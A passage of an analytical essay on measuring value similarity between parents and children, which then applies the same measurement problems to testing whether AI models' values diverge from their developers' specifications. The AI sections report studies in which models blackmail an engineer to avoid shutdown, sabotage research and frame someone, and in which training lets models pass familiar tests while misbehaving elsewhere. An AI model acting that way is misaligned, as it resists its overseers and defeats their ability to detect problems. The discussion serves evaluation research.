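The usual measure is the Portrait Values Questionnaire, one common version of which describes 40 people in a sentence or two each. For example, a person who wants a lot of money and expensive things represents the value of power. Respondents rate how much each person is like them from 1 to 6, and their score for a value is the average of three to six answers. Some people give high ratings to nearly everything, so researchers usually subtract each respondent's overall average from their scores, a step called centring that *Value incoherence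 precedes value change* describes. A positive score then means the respondent rates that value above their own average.

For *Do Not Leave Your Values at Home* (2014), Alfieri, Barni and colleagues gave this questionnaire to 184 Italians aged 20 to 25 and to both their parents. The table shows the average centred scores.

| Value | What it covers | Grown children | Fathers | Mothers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
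| Power | Status, wealth and control over others | −1.22 | −1.19 | −1.57 |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | −0.52 | −1.03 | −1.34 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure and enjoyment | −0.24 | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | −0.26 | −0.87 | −1.12 |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | 0.60 | 0.96 | 1.18 |
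| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Tradition | Respect for cultural and religious customs | −0.45 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social rules | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Security | Safety and stability | −0.09 | 0.45 | 0.36 |

Centring can change which generation appears to care more about a value. Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, surveyed 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11 and their parents. On the original scale, the children rated benevolence slightly higher than their mothers did, at 4.75 against 4.61. After centring, the mothers scored higher, at 0.86 against 0.75, because the children had given higher ratings overall. The mothers already scored higher on self-direction, and centring nearly doubled the difference, from 0.28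 to 0.52. The original scores measure how strongly people endorse a value, while the centred scores measure how much priority they give it over their other values, and a researcher might want to know either.

### The parents' own values, or those they want for the child

Suppose a mother loves risk and rates stimulation at 6, but wants her son to be more careful and hopes he will rate it at 3, which he does. The difference between them is three points if we compare his rating with her own, and zero if we compare it with her socialization values, the ones she wants him to hold.

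Studies differ in which of these they use. In *Parenting and adolescents' accuracy in perceiving parental values*, Israeli adolescents guessed the values their parents wanted them to hold, so they could be perfectly accurate without knowing what their parents valued for themselves.

Whitbeck and Gecas asked parents about both their own values and their socialization values, meaning the values they wanted their children to hold. The best predictor of whether children shared their parents' values was how accurately the children perceived these socialization values. Projection alone could explain this link, because children who assume that their parents want them to have the values they already have will be right whenever the family happens to agree. We therefore can't conclude from this finding that children adopt their parents' values once they understand what their parents want.

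*Parent-Child Value Similarity in Families with Young Children* (Döring, Makarova and colleagues, 2017) shows how much the choice matters. The study covered 261 Swiss families with children aged 7 to 9. The parents filled in the questionnaire once for themselves and once, together, as they would want their child to answer it. On a standardized scale where 0 is a person's own average, the parents wanted their children to score −0.30 on conservation, which includes following rules and keeping safe. The children scored 0.02, so they cared more about these things than their parents wanted them to. But a representative sample of Swiss adults scored −0.08 for themselves, only 0.10 below the children.

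These gaps are approximate because the children ranked pictures while the adults rated written descriptions. Still, the children in 157 German families also scored about 0.2 higher on conservation than their parents wanted, and hardly differed from German adults in general.

Comparing children's values with their parents' own values shows whether the generations differ. Comparing them with the parents' socialization values, which are the values parents want their children to hold, shows whether the parents got what they hoped for. A child may differ from her parents and still hold the values they wanted her to have.

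### Four statistics and what they miss

Alfieri and colleagues' table compares the generations' averages, which differ most for hedonism, by about one standard deviation for both fathers and mothers. Averages are easy to understand, but opposite differences in different families cancel out, as they did in the 1965 ratings of labour unions.

Percentage agreement counts the pairs who give the same answer. The result depends heavily on how many answers people can choose from, as the seven-step and three-step party scales of 1965 showed. The measure also counts slightly different answers and opposite answers equally as disagreement.

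A correlation across parent-child pairs ignores any gap between the generations' averages, and it covers only one value at a time. *Similarity of vocational interest profiles within families* found correlations of .25 or less between parents' and children's interests in different kinds of work. It points out that such correlations do not show how similar two people's whole profiles are. The correlations also mix similarity in particular interests with similarity in how high people's ratings are overall.

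For that reason, many recent studies instead correlate one parent's profile of scores on all ten values with the child's, which gives each pair its own coefficient. Among Alfieri and colleagues' families, the average coefficient ranged from .28 for fathers and sons to .46 for mothers and daughters. Individual pairs ranged from −.75 to .94, so some grown children had nearly the same priorities as a parent and others had nearly the reverse. Three measures of relationship quality (conflict, admiration and satisfaction) together accounted for only 5% of the variation in similarity between fathers and children and 9% between mothers and children. Closeness had also hardly been related to agreement in 1965.

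A profile correlation shows whether two people put values in a similar order with similar spacing, but not how strongly they hold them. A mother who scores 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 on five values and a daughter who scores 3, 2.75, 2.5, 2.25 and 2 have a correlation of exactly 1, even though the mother has firm priorities and the daughter hardly prefers one value to another. The typical difference between their scores (the square root of the average squared difference) shows their actual distance more clearly, and it is about 1.2 points.

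### What the whole population shares

A high profile correlation may also have little to do with the family. Most people everywhere care more about kindness than about power, so any two members of a population will tend to have similar profiles. A population's average profile is called its normative profile. In this invented example, a parent and child each differ from the normative profile on two values.

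| | Kindness | Safety | Freedom | Success | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population average | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Parent | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Child | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Parent minus population | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Child minus population | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The parent's and child's scores correlate at .71 only because both resemble the rest of the population, so the correlation doesn't show that the family has passed on its values. The parent cares more about safety and less about success than most people do, and the child differs from most people in the opposite direction. After we subtract the population's average from both profiles, the correlation is −1.

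Subtracting the normative profile doesn't change the distance between the parent and child, who are still two points apart on safety and on success. So the profile matters when we ask whether parents and children are more alike than strangers, but not when we ask how far apart they are. The agreement that the subtraction removes is also real, since this parent and child both put kindness first and power last.

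When Döring and colleagues removed the national profile, the average correlation between a parent's and child's value profiles fell from .53 to .09 in the Swiss families and from .46 to .06 in the German families. We would expect this if parents and children had little in common beyond the values of their country. Swiss mothers' profiles correlated with the national one at .88 on average, and their children's at .80. If a mother and child shared nothing else, their profiles would correlate at roughly .88 × .80, or .70, which is more than enough to explain the .53.

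However, the researchers subtracted the national profile from the parents' scores only. In the invented example, this would give a correlation of 0 instead of −1, because the child's profile would still consist mostly of what everyone shares. The low correlations of .09 and .06 may therefore understate any family likeness.

The subtraction also casts doubt on the study's main finding, that parents who want their children to be caring and helpful have values more like their children's, especially after this step. Such parents probably value care and help more than most people do, so these values stand out in what remains of their profiles. Nearly all children also rank these values highly, so these parents would seem to resemble almost any child, including other people's.

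The size of the national effect depends on the country. Barni, Knafo and colleagues (2014), in *Parent-Child Value Similarity Across and Within Cultures*, compared 212 pairs of mothers and adolescents from northern Italy with 222 Jewish and Arab pairs from Israel. In Italy, where people's values are more uniform, mothers and adolescents were similar mostly because both were close to the national norm. In Israel, some similarity specific to the pair remained after the researchers adjusted for normative profiles, particularly among Arab families. A high raw correlation in a uniform country may thus be weaker evidence about families than a lower one in a divided country.

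The result also depends on which population's profile researchers subtract. If they subtract only Israel's national profile, an Arab mother's and daughter's values may still look similar because they share the norms of an Arab minority. Barni and colleagues considered ethnic as well as national profiles, which helps, but researchers could keep dividing the population by religion, class and town. Each division would remove more of the similarity, including some that parents had passed on to their children.

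Researchers can also find out what families add by comparing real parent-child pairs with random pairs of parents and other people's children, as Mandemakers and Dykstra did with reports of contact. This requires no national survey, and the random pairs already share whatever the whole sample has in common. According to Omnicuris, a medical education website, Li and colleagues did this in 2026 with 1,055 Chinese parent-child pairs and found that the real pairs were significantly more alike than the random ones. The difference was smaller for some values, such as achievement, when the children were young adults. In a sample that large, even a small difference can be statistically significant, so the finding shows that families matter but not how much.

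The averages and standard deviations published by Alfieri and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how similar the values of randomly paired parents and grown children would be. A grown child's values should correlate at about .3 with those of a random father from the sample and at about .35 with those of a random mother. The real parent-child pairs averaged about .4. If this estimate is right, most of the similarity between parents and their children was not specific to the family.

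Barni, Alfieri and colleagues (2013), in *Overall and unique similarities between parents' values and adolescent or emerging adult children's values*, reached a compatible result with 423 Italian families that had adolescent or young adult children. The young adults' values were more like their parents' than the adolescents' were, but this difference disappeared when the researchers removed the similarity that came from shared culture. Growing up seems to have brought the children closer to Italian values in general rather than to their own parents' values.

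### How random error makes people look different

People's answers vary from one occasion to the next, and a short questionnaire captures a broad value only imperfectly. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people instead of such random error. If the errors of parent and child are unrelated, then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of parents' scores × reliability of children's scores)

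If the measures of parents' and children's values each have a reliability of .5, a true correlation of .60 between those values will appear as .60 × √(.5 × .5) = .30. A researcher could easily take this for a weak family resemblance.

Reliabilities that low do occur. Alfieri and colleagues estimated reliability from how well people's answers to different questions about the same value agreed. For tradition it was .50 among the grown children, .53 among fathers and .60 among mothers, while for most other values it was above .70. A true correlation of .60 between parents and children would appear as only about .32 for tradition, but as at least .42 for a value measured with a reliability of .70 or more in both groups. Families might seem to agree less about tradition only because the questions about it were less reliable.

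Random error makes two people's scores differ even when their values are the same, though on average it creates no difference between the averages of two large groups. Suppose a mother and son have exactly the same values and the reliability of both their scores is .5. Half the variance of each score is then error, so the difference between their scores has as much variance as a single score. Their scores will typically differ by one standard deviation, as much as the gap in hedonism between the generations in Alfieri and colleagues' study.

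Asking more questions reduces the error. Dalton (1980), in *Reassessing Parental Socialization*, corrected the 1965 answers by estimating what the answers to several questions on each subject had in common, and found substantial family agreement on subjects other than party. Combining narrow values into broad groups has a similar effect. In *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults*, which used a 57-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire, the four broad groups had reliabilities from .81 to .90. But a broad score can hide a real disagreement, such as one between a daughter who values security and a father who values tradition.

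Researchers can also estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. When both reliabilities are .5, this doubles the correlation and also doubles its sampling error. The correction requires knowing the reliabilities, but Cole and Preacher (2014) found that about 64% of the articles they reviewed lacked this information for at least one variable.

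Even a high reliability of this kind does not rule out consistent errors. A man who always overstates his generosity will give consistent answers to every question about it. *Familial Similarity and Heritability of Personality Traits and Life Satisfaction* argues that studies that rely on a single method misjudge how alike relatives are. The researchers asked more than 2,500 Estonians, and someone who knew each of them well, usually a partner, to describe the participant's personality. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Inherited traits can be overstated, study shows*, combining the two sources put the heritability of these traits at about 40%, compared with 25% in a typical study of self-descriptions. The estimate is based on how alike relatives are, so self-descriptions alone must have understated the likeness. Values may differ from personality traits in this respect, but most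 studies of parents' and children's values also rely on what people say about themselves.

In the German twin study, correlations between relatives were all below .50. Kandler and colleagues attributed the likeness between parents and children mainly to shared genes, and most of the variation in values to experiences that family members do not share. In such an analysis, however, random error also counts as unshared experience. The value scores had reliabilities of about .6 to .8, so a good part of what looks like individual experience may be noise.

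### Do both generations understand the questions alike?

A mother and son who both rate the importance of pleasure at 4 agree only if they mean the same thing by pleasure. Barni and Knafo (2012), in *Value Systems of Fathers, Mothers and Adolescents*, tested for shared meaning indirectly, by looking at which answers went together in 381 Italian families, each with a child aged 15 to 19. They drew separate maps for fathers, mothers and adolescents, placing two questions close together if people who scored high on one tended to score high on the other. If the generations understand the values alike, the maps should match.

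They matched quite well. All three contained Schwartz's two main oppositions, and about 90% of the questions were where his theory placed them. But hedonism lay close to power and achievement for parents, and nearer to stimulation and self-direction for adolescents. Barni and Knafo suggest that parents see the pursuit of pleasure as putting oneself first, at the expense of people who depend on them, while adolescents see it as being open to new experiences and friends.

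They therefore advise against comparing parents' and adolescents' scores for hedonism. They also recommend merging tradition with conformity, because adolescents did not distinguish between the two, and universalism with benevolence, because mothers did not.

If the young adults in Alfieri and colleagues' sample understood hedonism as these adolescents did, the largest gap in the table is also the hardest to interpret. The children may have been rating something different from what their parents disapproved of, so the gap may not mean that they wanted more of it.

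Alternatively, perhaps both generations mean the same thing by pleasure, but parents of teenagers have to give up more for it than teenagers do. A mother who goes out every night leaves someone at home, so among parents a love of pleasure would go with selfishness. We can't tell from the maps which explanation is right, but asking people to explain their answers might help.

### Words and conduct

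All these questionnaires record what people say they value. *Accounting for parent-child value congruence* (2008) lists studies that relate values to drinking, risky sex, behaviour at work, and helping or harming others, so the answers have some connection to behaviour. But a relation across many people can hold even if many of them do not live by the values they report. A father and daughter who both rate honesty at 6 may differ greatly if only one of them tells the truth when it puts them at a disadvantage.

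*Relational identification with parents, parenting, and parent-child value similarity among adolescents* (2012) found that adolescents who saw a mismatch between their parents' words and deeds identified with them less and were less willing to accept the values they thought their parents held. But a son who rejects what his father says may still follow what his father does, in which case a survey would show a difference in values even though the two act alike.

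Conduct is also an imperfect measure, because people with the same values act differently in different circumstances. A student who gives nothing to charity may care as much about the poor as his well-paid mother, who gives every month. A fair comparison would put both in the same situation, or at least allow for what each could afford. It also helps to know why they act or answer as they do. *Intergenerational Transmission of Values* (2024), a study of 325 Italian mothers and adolescents, argues that similarity is more informative when researchers also know whether the child had personal reasons for accepting or rejecting the mother's values. An adolescent who agrees only to avoid an argument may stop agreeing once she leaves home.

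### What a claim of divergence must specify

Alfieri and colleagues' results support the claim that, in 184 families from northern Italy, grown children rated hedonism about one standard deviation higher, relative to their other values, than their parents rated it for themselves. Someone could repeat the study and find this claim wrong, because it specifies the people, the value, the scoring and the statistic, and makes clear that the comparison is with the parents' own values. The broader claim that young Italians have abandoned their parents' values is too vague to test.

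Comparing parents' and children's values requires evidence that both generations understood the questions alike, and the Italian maps give some reason to doubt this for hedonism. A claim about how people live also needs evidence about their conduct. To show that these children are less like their parents than children used to be, a study would have to compare them with an earlier generation, using the same questions and allowing for any change in reliability or in the values the whole population shares.

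A claim about one family requires more evidence than a claim about many, because measurement errors do not average out over two people. Before concluding that a son has moved away from his mother's values, we should ask them both the same questions again a few weeks later. If her new answers differ from her earlier ones as much as they differ from his, the questionnaire has not shown that the two disagree.

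## How can one measure whether an AI system's values have diverged from those intended?

Companies that build AI systems also try to pass on values, and they need to know whether they have succeeded. Most of their systems are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. These models learn first from huge amounts of text and then from further training in how to respond. Researchers test them with questionnaires, dilemmas and staged temptations, and run into many of the same problems as researchers who study families. This comparison is an inference from two separate bodies of work, since the people who test models were not studying parents and children.

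A model's values here means stable patterns in what it says, chooses and does. A model that warns users about false claims in many different conversations, even when they would rather not hear it, values honesty in this sense. The definition does not assume that the model feels or wants anything. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) likewise uses "values" and "actions" as constructs for measurement, without claiming that models resemble people.

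The patterns have to be stable to be compared with the values the developer intended. If a model ranks honesty above loyalty when honesty is the first option but below it when honesty is the second, it has no stable ranking that could match the developer's or diverge from it.

### Diverged from what?

Whether an AI system's values have diverged depends on what they are compared with. Suppose a user preparing to address the board asks for a paragraph saying, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely save the company 50%. An older version of a model writes it as asked, while the new version adds that nobody can promise such savings. The new version has moved away from its predecessor and from what this user wants, but it may have moved closer to what the developer intended.

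The most convenient standard for comparison is a specification, the developer's written statement of how its model should behave and what it should value. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) is the final authority on Claude's intended character, though it says that the model's behaviour may not match. It covers Anthropic's general-access models and says that some specialised models don't fully fit it, so a specialised model's departure from it might be deliberate.

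Specifications also change. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), Anthropic's constitution had fewer than 350 words in 2022, and the company has since replaced it twice. OpenAI also revises its specification, the Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026), Guo and Wolfe, who work at OpenAI, tested the company's models on 596 short conversations covering 225 Model Spec clauses. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them and the later GPT-5 Thinking in 89%. But Guo and Wolfe expected some increase because the Model Spec had changed since OpenAI trained the older models. To separate the effect of better training from that of changes to the specification, researchers would also have to score each model against the version in force when its developer trained it.

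The choice of document can matter even more in comparisons between companies. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored Anthropic's models at 0.82 out of 1 on Anthropic's specification, OpenAI's at 0.76 on OpenAI's, and Google's at 0.64 on Google's. But for Google it used 23 rules from 2022 for Sparrow, a research chatbot. Google's low score may therefore be weak evidence of whether its newer Gemini models behave as the company wants.

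Even the right document can fail to express what its writers meant. One statement in the Model Spec asked models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. When models explained how to perform CPR, the graders in Ahmed and colleagues' study marked them as violating this statement, although CPR might prevent the harm. The researchers blamed the statement's wording. In such a case, the model has departed from the text but has presumably done what its writers wanted.

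The developers' own values are a different standard from the values they intend the model to have, just as parents' own values differ from the values they want their children to hold (their socialization values). A company whose employees love political argument may want a model that stays out of it. Such a model would differ from its developers and still be what they intended. Users' values are a harder standard to apply because users disagree, so a model can hardly move towards some users without moving away from others.

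The natural way to measure change in a model's values is to compare the model with an earlier version of itself. *Value Drifts* (2025) asked models open-ended questions, such as whether to stop immigration, at several points during the later stages of training, and measured when and how far the stance of their answers shifted. The training may have been meant to produce such a shift, so drift from an earlier version is not by itself divergence from what the developer intended.

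### What nearly every model has in common

In studies of families, a parent and child can have similar value profiles simply because both resemble everyone else, and the same is true of AI models. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) had six models from different developers choose between Schwartz's values in short scenarios. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash Lite, Grok 4.1 Fast and Mimo V2 Flash. All six had security and universalism among their top three values. Claude ranked power last, and the other five ranked hedonism last.

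If a developer wanted its model to care about everyone's welfare and not about power, it would find that most of these models, including its competitors', closely match that aim. This agreement is real and welcome, but it does not show that the developer's training caused it, and it is weak evidence that the model has also adopted the less common parts of the specification.

Testing other developers' models against the same specification gives a baseline. Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models from six developers and found that Anthropic's models complied with OpenAI's specification better overall than OpenAI's own models did. A model can therefore score well on that specification without being trained on it.

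The exception was the statement about refusals, which OpenAI wanted to be about a sentence long, with a brief apology and no preaching. Most models did poorly on this, and only OpenAI's GPT models did well. Claude's refusals were often long and included remarks that a reader could take as judgmental. A preference for short refusals is hardly a deep value, but few other models share it, so it is better evidence than a high honesty score would be that OpenAI's models learned what OpenAI intended.

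Anthropic has built a test around such differences. *Constitutional Adherence*, a web page, describes 40 areas in which the constitution calls for something more specific than a generally well-behaved model would do by default. A second model invents situations in which the constitution and that default behavior conflict, and scores run from −3 for a clear violation to +3. All the models scored close to zero on the constitution's absolute prohibitions, so that part of the test did not distinguish between them. Anthropic included this assessment in its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview and reported in July that Claude Opus 5 scored particularly high on adherence. That result would be more informative if we also knew how a competitor's model scored on the same 40 areas.

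### Contested cases

Another way to get past the obvious agreement is to make a model choose between two good things. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) paired values from a list of 3,307 that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, then generated more than 300,000 requests in which a model could not fully satisfy both values in a pair. One of these is the request about cloud computing, where doing what the user asks conflicts with the good of the business.

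They put the requests to twelve models and scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). They called disagreement high when the standard deviation of the models' scores reached 1.5 on at least one of the two values. Then they drew samples of 1,000 requests and had three models (Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3) decide by majority vote whether five OpenAI models, including o3 itself, had complied with OpenAI's specification. In the table, ambiguous answers count as failures.

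| Requests in the sample | All five models complied | All five failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

Someone who tested these models only on random requests would conclude that they nearly always follow their specification, and contested requests would lead to a quite different conclusion. But the method itself accounts for part of the fall from 76% to 18%, because five models' answers to the same request are less likely to all be acceptable when they differ greatly.

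The rise in requests that all five models failed is more informative, because a wide range of answers should make at least one more likely to comply with the specification. Zhang and colleagues think the specification is often at fault in these cases, and they found principles in it that contradict each other. A model that must break one principle to keep another will fail whatever its values are. Some contested requests may also be harder to answer well, so a failure by all five is a reason to reread the specification rather than proof that it is inconsistent.

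On the contested requests, Claude models tended to give priority to ethical responsibility, Gemini to emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok to efficiency. These are comparisons among the twelve models, so they do not show whether Claude cares more or less about ethics than Anthropic intended.

Forced choices can produce a preference where there is hardly any. An earlier study by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on the country. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and it again favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it every time.

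The neutral answers do not quite prove that the preference was an illusion. Training may have taught GPT-4o to say that all lives count equally, while a slight leaning still affects its choices when it has to pick. If the leaning is consistent across repeated trials and different wordings, it could matter in a system that allocates medical supplies. Calling it a firm conviction would still be misleading, so a test of trade-offs should include a version that allows a tie.

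### When is a change more than noise?

Researchers need to repeat their questions to a model just as they do with a mother and son, though this is much easier with a model. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) distinguishes test-retest reliability, which is consistency when researchers repeat the identical question, from parallel-forms reliability, which is consistency when they ask the same thing in different words.

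Most models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, but *A validity-guided workflow* warns that setting it to zero does not make retesting unnecessary. Small differences in the computer's arithmetic can still change an answer, and a developer may update a model without telling anyone. A researcher who compares answers from March and June must therefore check that both came from exactly the same version, because an update might have caused the apparent instability.

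A model's answer to a single question is fairly unreliable. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), three questionnaire items appeared twice with identical prompts, and 50 models gave exactly the same answer both times in 70.5% of the usable pairs. Averages were much steadier. For 35 questions that appeared in two different questionnaires, the models' average answers in the two correlated at .915. As with people, asking more questions reduces the error, and a change in one answer is only weak evidence that a model's values have changed.

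The effect of wording is more troublesome, because repeating the same question does not remove it. Khan and colleagues asked five leading models of the time 180 survey questions. They reversed the order of the answers, or asked for the number of an answer instead of its text, neither of which should affect anyone's opinion. The models' answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries whose people had answered the same questions. A researcher could have mistaken a change in the question's format for a model's drift from one country's outlook to another's.

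Those models are old, and newer ones may be less sensitive, but anyone who reports drift should still know how much the wording affects the results. Suppose an older version of a model chooses the honest option in 80% of 1,000 runs, and a new version does so in 76%. Random variation alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. But if rewording the scenario can shift the older version's rate anywhere between 70% and 90%, a four-point difference on one wording is poor evidence that the new version cares less about honesty. The researcher should compare the two versions on many wordings and check whether the difference keeps the same direction.

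*Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* tested for both sensitivity to framing and unstable answers by telling scenarios in different ways and repeating some of them unchanged after three to four weeks. If a model makes the same choice when a scenario is repeated unchanged but a different choice when the story is told differently, it is sensitive to framing. If its choice changes on the identical scenario, its answers are unstable.

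### What a model says and what it chooses

A model's descriptions of itself can be consistent and still be a poor guide to its behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that models' self-descriptions hardly changed from run to run, with correlations of at least .965, but according to its title, they did not match the models' behaviour.

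Shen and colleagues tested whether the values a model states match the actions it chooses. They used 56 of Schwartz's specific values, such as loyalty and social power, in 132 settings that each combined a country with a topic like work or religion. They asked each of seven models whether it agreed with a value, and separately had it choose between an action that expressed the value and one that rejected it. For example, a model said it disagreed with "social power" at work in India but chose to make decisions for the team and enforce its deadlines. Across all settings, the stated value and the chosen action conflicted in 14% to 19% of cases.

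A low conflict rate can be misleading here, because most of the answers were "agree" and a model could often match its own statements by chance. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest of the models, had a conflict in 19% of cases. By a rough calculation from the published figures, it would have had one in about 22% of cases if its choices had been unrelated to its statements. GPT-4o-mini had a conflict in 15% of cases, against about 29% expected by chance. The two models had similar conflict rates, but only GPT-4o-mini's statements were much use for predicting its choices.

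How well a model's stated values match its choices also depends on whether it may decline to choose between two values. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 values for each of 24 models, first by asking in the abstract which of two values mattered more and then by using the model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When they forced an answer both times, the two rankings for one large model, Llama 3.1 405B, correlated at about .2. When they allowed "equal preference" or "depends" in the abstract questions and dropped those answers, the correlation rose to about .7. Apparently, many of the forced answers in the first ranking were arbitrary choices between values that the model did not consistently rank.

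But when the researchers allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Some models chose a neutral answer almost every time, which left too few decisions for a ranking. The same model can therefore appear to follow its stated values or ignore them depending on which answers are allowed, so anyone who reports a gap between a model's words and choices should specify the allowed answers.

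These choices are still only between descriptions of actions, and picking the sentence "I make decisions for my team" from two options is different from taking charge of a team. Tests in which the model writes a real reply, as in Zhang and colleagues' study, or operates software come closer to measuring how it acts.

A model's knowledge of a specification is even weaker evidence of how it behaves. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tested models with a quiz about a constitution. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, answered 98.3% of a sample of 240 questions correctly when given the text, so it needed only to read the document. Likewise, adolescents can know which values their parents want them to hold without holding any of them.

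### Passing a familiar test

Researchers at Anthropic have shown how a model can pass a test without improving much elsewhere. In 2025 the company reported that models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several ways of training this out of Claude Sonnet 4, an older model that misbehaved in 22% of runs across three such tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime).

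Researchers first generated thousands of scenarios much like the tests and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted the temptation to misbehave. This lowered the rate of misbehavior only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the transcripts also showed the AI reasoning about its values, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much training data.

Training directly on cases like these seemed to almost solve the problem on the tests themselves, but it did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of situations. The same thing happened outside the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios. It hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training relied on other methods.

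One of those methods trained the AI on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. The AI in these conversations is never tempted and has no tools it could use to do harm. Kutasov and colleagues matched the improvement on the tests with about a twenty-eighth of the training data, and the resulting model also did better in the separate audit. Another method used documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment it cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

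A calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters how similar the training was to the test. Suppose we think there is an even chance that a model has the intended values, and that a model with them would pass the test 95% of the time. If a model without them would pass only 30% of the time, a pass raises the chance that this model has them to 76%. But if training on similar cases has taught even a model without them to pass 90% of the time, a pass raises the chance only to 51%, so we learn almost nothing from the same result. Kutasov and colleagues call direct training on the test risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

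Training on particular cases can have wider effects. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three small models on survey questions to which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly gave different answers. They varied the share of answers that came from each group, and used only some of the questions in training. On those questions, even when reworded, the models favoured the more common side by a wider margin than in the training data. On the other questions, the models shifted in the same direction but less far. A developer who tested only the topics covered in training would have correctly identified the direction of the shift but overestimated its size on other topics.

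Two models can score similarly on a questionnaire but differ in how easily their answers change. Liu and colleagues compared versions of one model that all ended up siding with Republicans, so a questionnaire would have shown little difference between them. Some had leaned that way since the first stage of training, while others had started out neutral. When the researchers tried to change the models' answers, one intervention that left their internal settings alone flipped 2% of answers in the first group and 10% in the second.

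Kutasov and colleagues considered whether Claude might merely have memorised the constitution. Models that recalled the text better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less, which suggests that they had absorbed more than the words. However, even Claude Opus 4.5 answered differently when asked "what do you think" instead of "what does Claude think". Similarly, a son might be able to describe what his family believes but say something else when asked for his own opinion.

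### What copies make possible

Researchers can put thousands of identical copies of a model in the same situation and change one detail at a time. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, gave the AI in one scenario a name other than Claude and found that it misbehaved more. Researchers can't repeat a child's upbringing with a different name or with one conversation removed. Developers can also save a model at each stage of training and question the earlier versions again, whereas researchers could interview the students of 1965 at eighteen only once.

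Testing many copies of a model solves the problem of sampling error, which makes it hard to draw conclusions about one mother and son in a family study, but testers still have to choose the right situations. If a model passes 3,000 independent runs without a failure, we can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs of that kind. That would still allow up to 1,000 failures in a million similar conversations, and we learn very little from these runs about other kinds of conversation. Kutasov and colleagues likewise note that Claude Opus 4.5's score of zero on the blackmail tests does not rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not test.

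Broader searches help find divergences. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* breaks Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable rules and OpenAI's specification into 197, and uses an automated tester to put models under pressure over several turns of conversation. It adds a second kind of search because these multi-turn tests miss some failures that a single message can trigger. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan argues that developers should publish how well their models follow their specifications and how they ensure it. Outsiders would also need developers to disclose how closely the training resembled the tests in order to interpret such scores.

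A developer may not know whether a model's values have diverged from those intended, because the model may have seen the test during training. Children rarely see a values questionnaire before a researcher gives it to them, but a language model learns from much of the public internet, where researchers publish their tests and discuss the right answers. To avoid this problem, Kutasov and colleagues used models whose initial training on text had finished before Anthropic published its scenario testing whether a model would use blackmail. Models trained later need to be tested with unpublished scenarios.

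## Whose judgement of an AI system's values can be trusted?

The people who decide what a model's test scores mean have interests of their own. Most work for the developer and some for outside evaluators, and both groups use AI models to help them, including the model being assessed. Bengtson and Kuypers thought that parents and children misjudge each other because of what each has invested. People who judge an AI system may misjudge it for the same reason. They can also pass errors on to each other, because an outside evaluator often works from the developer's evidence, and the developer works partly from what the model wrote about itself.

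### What developers stand to gain

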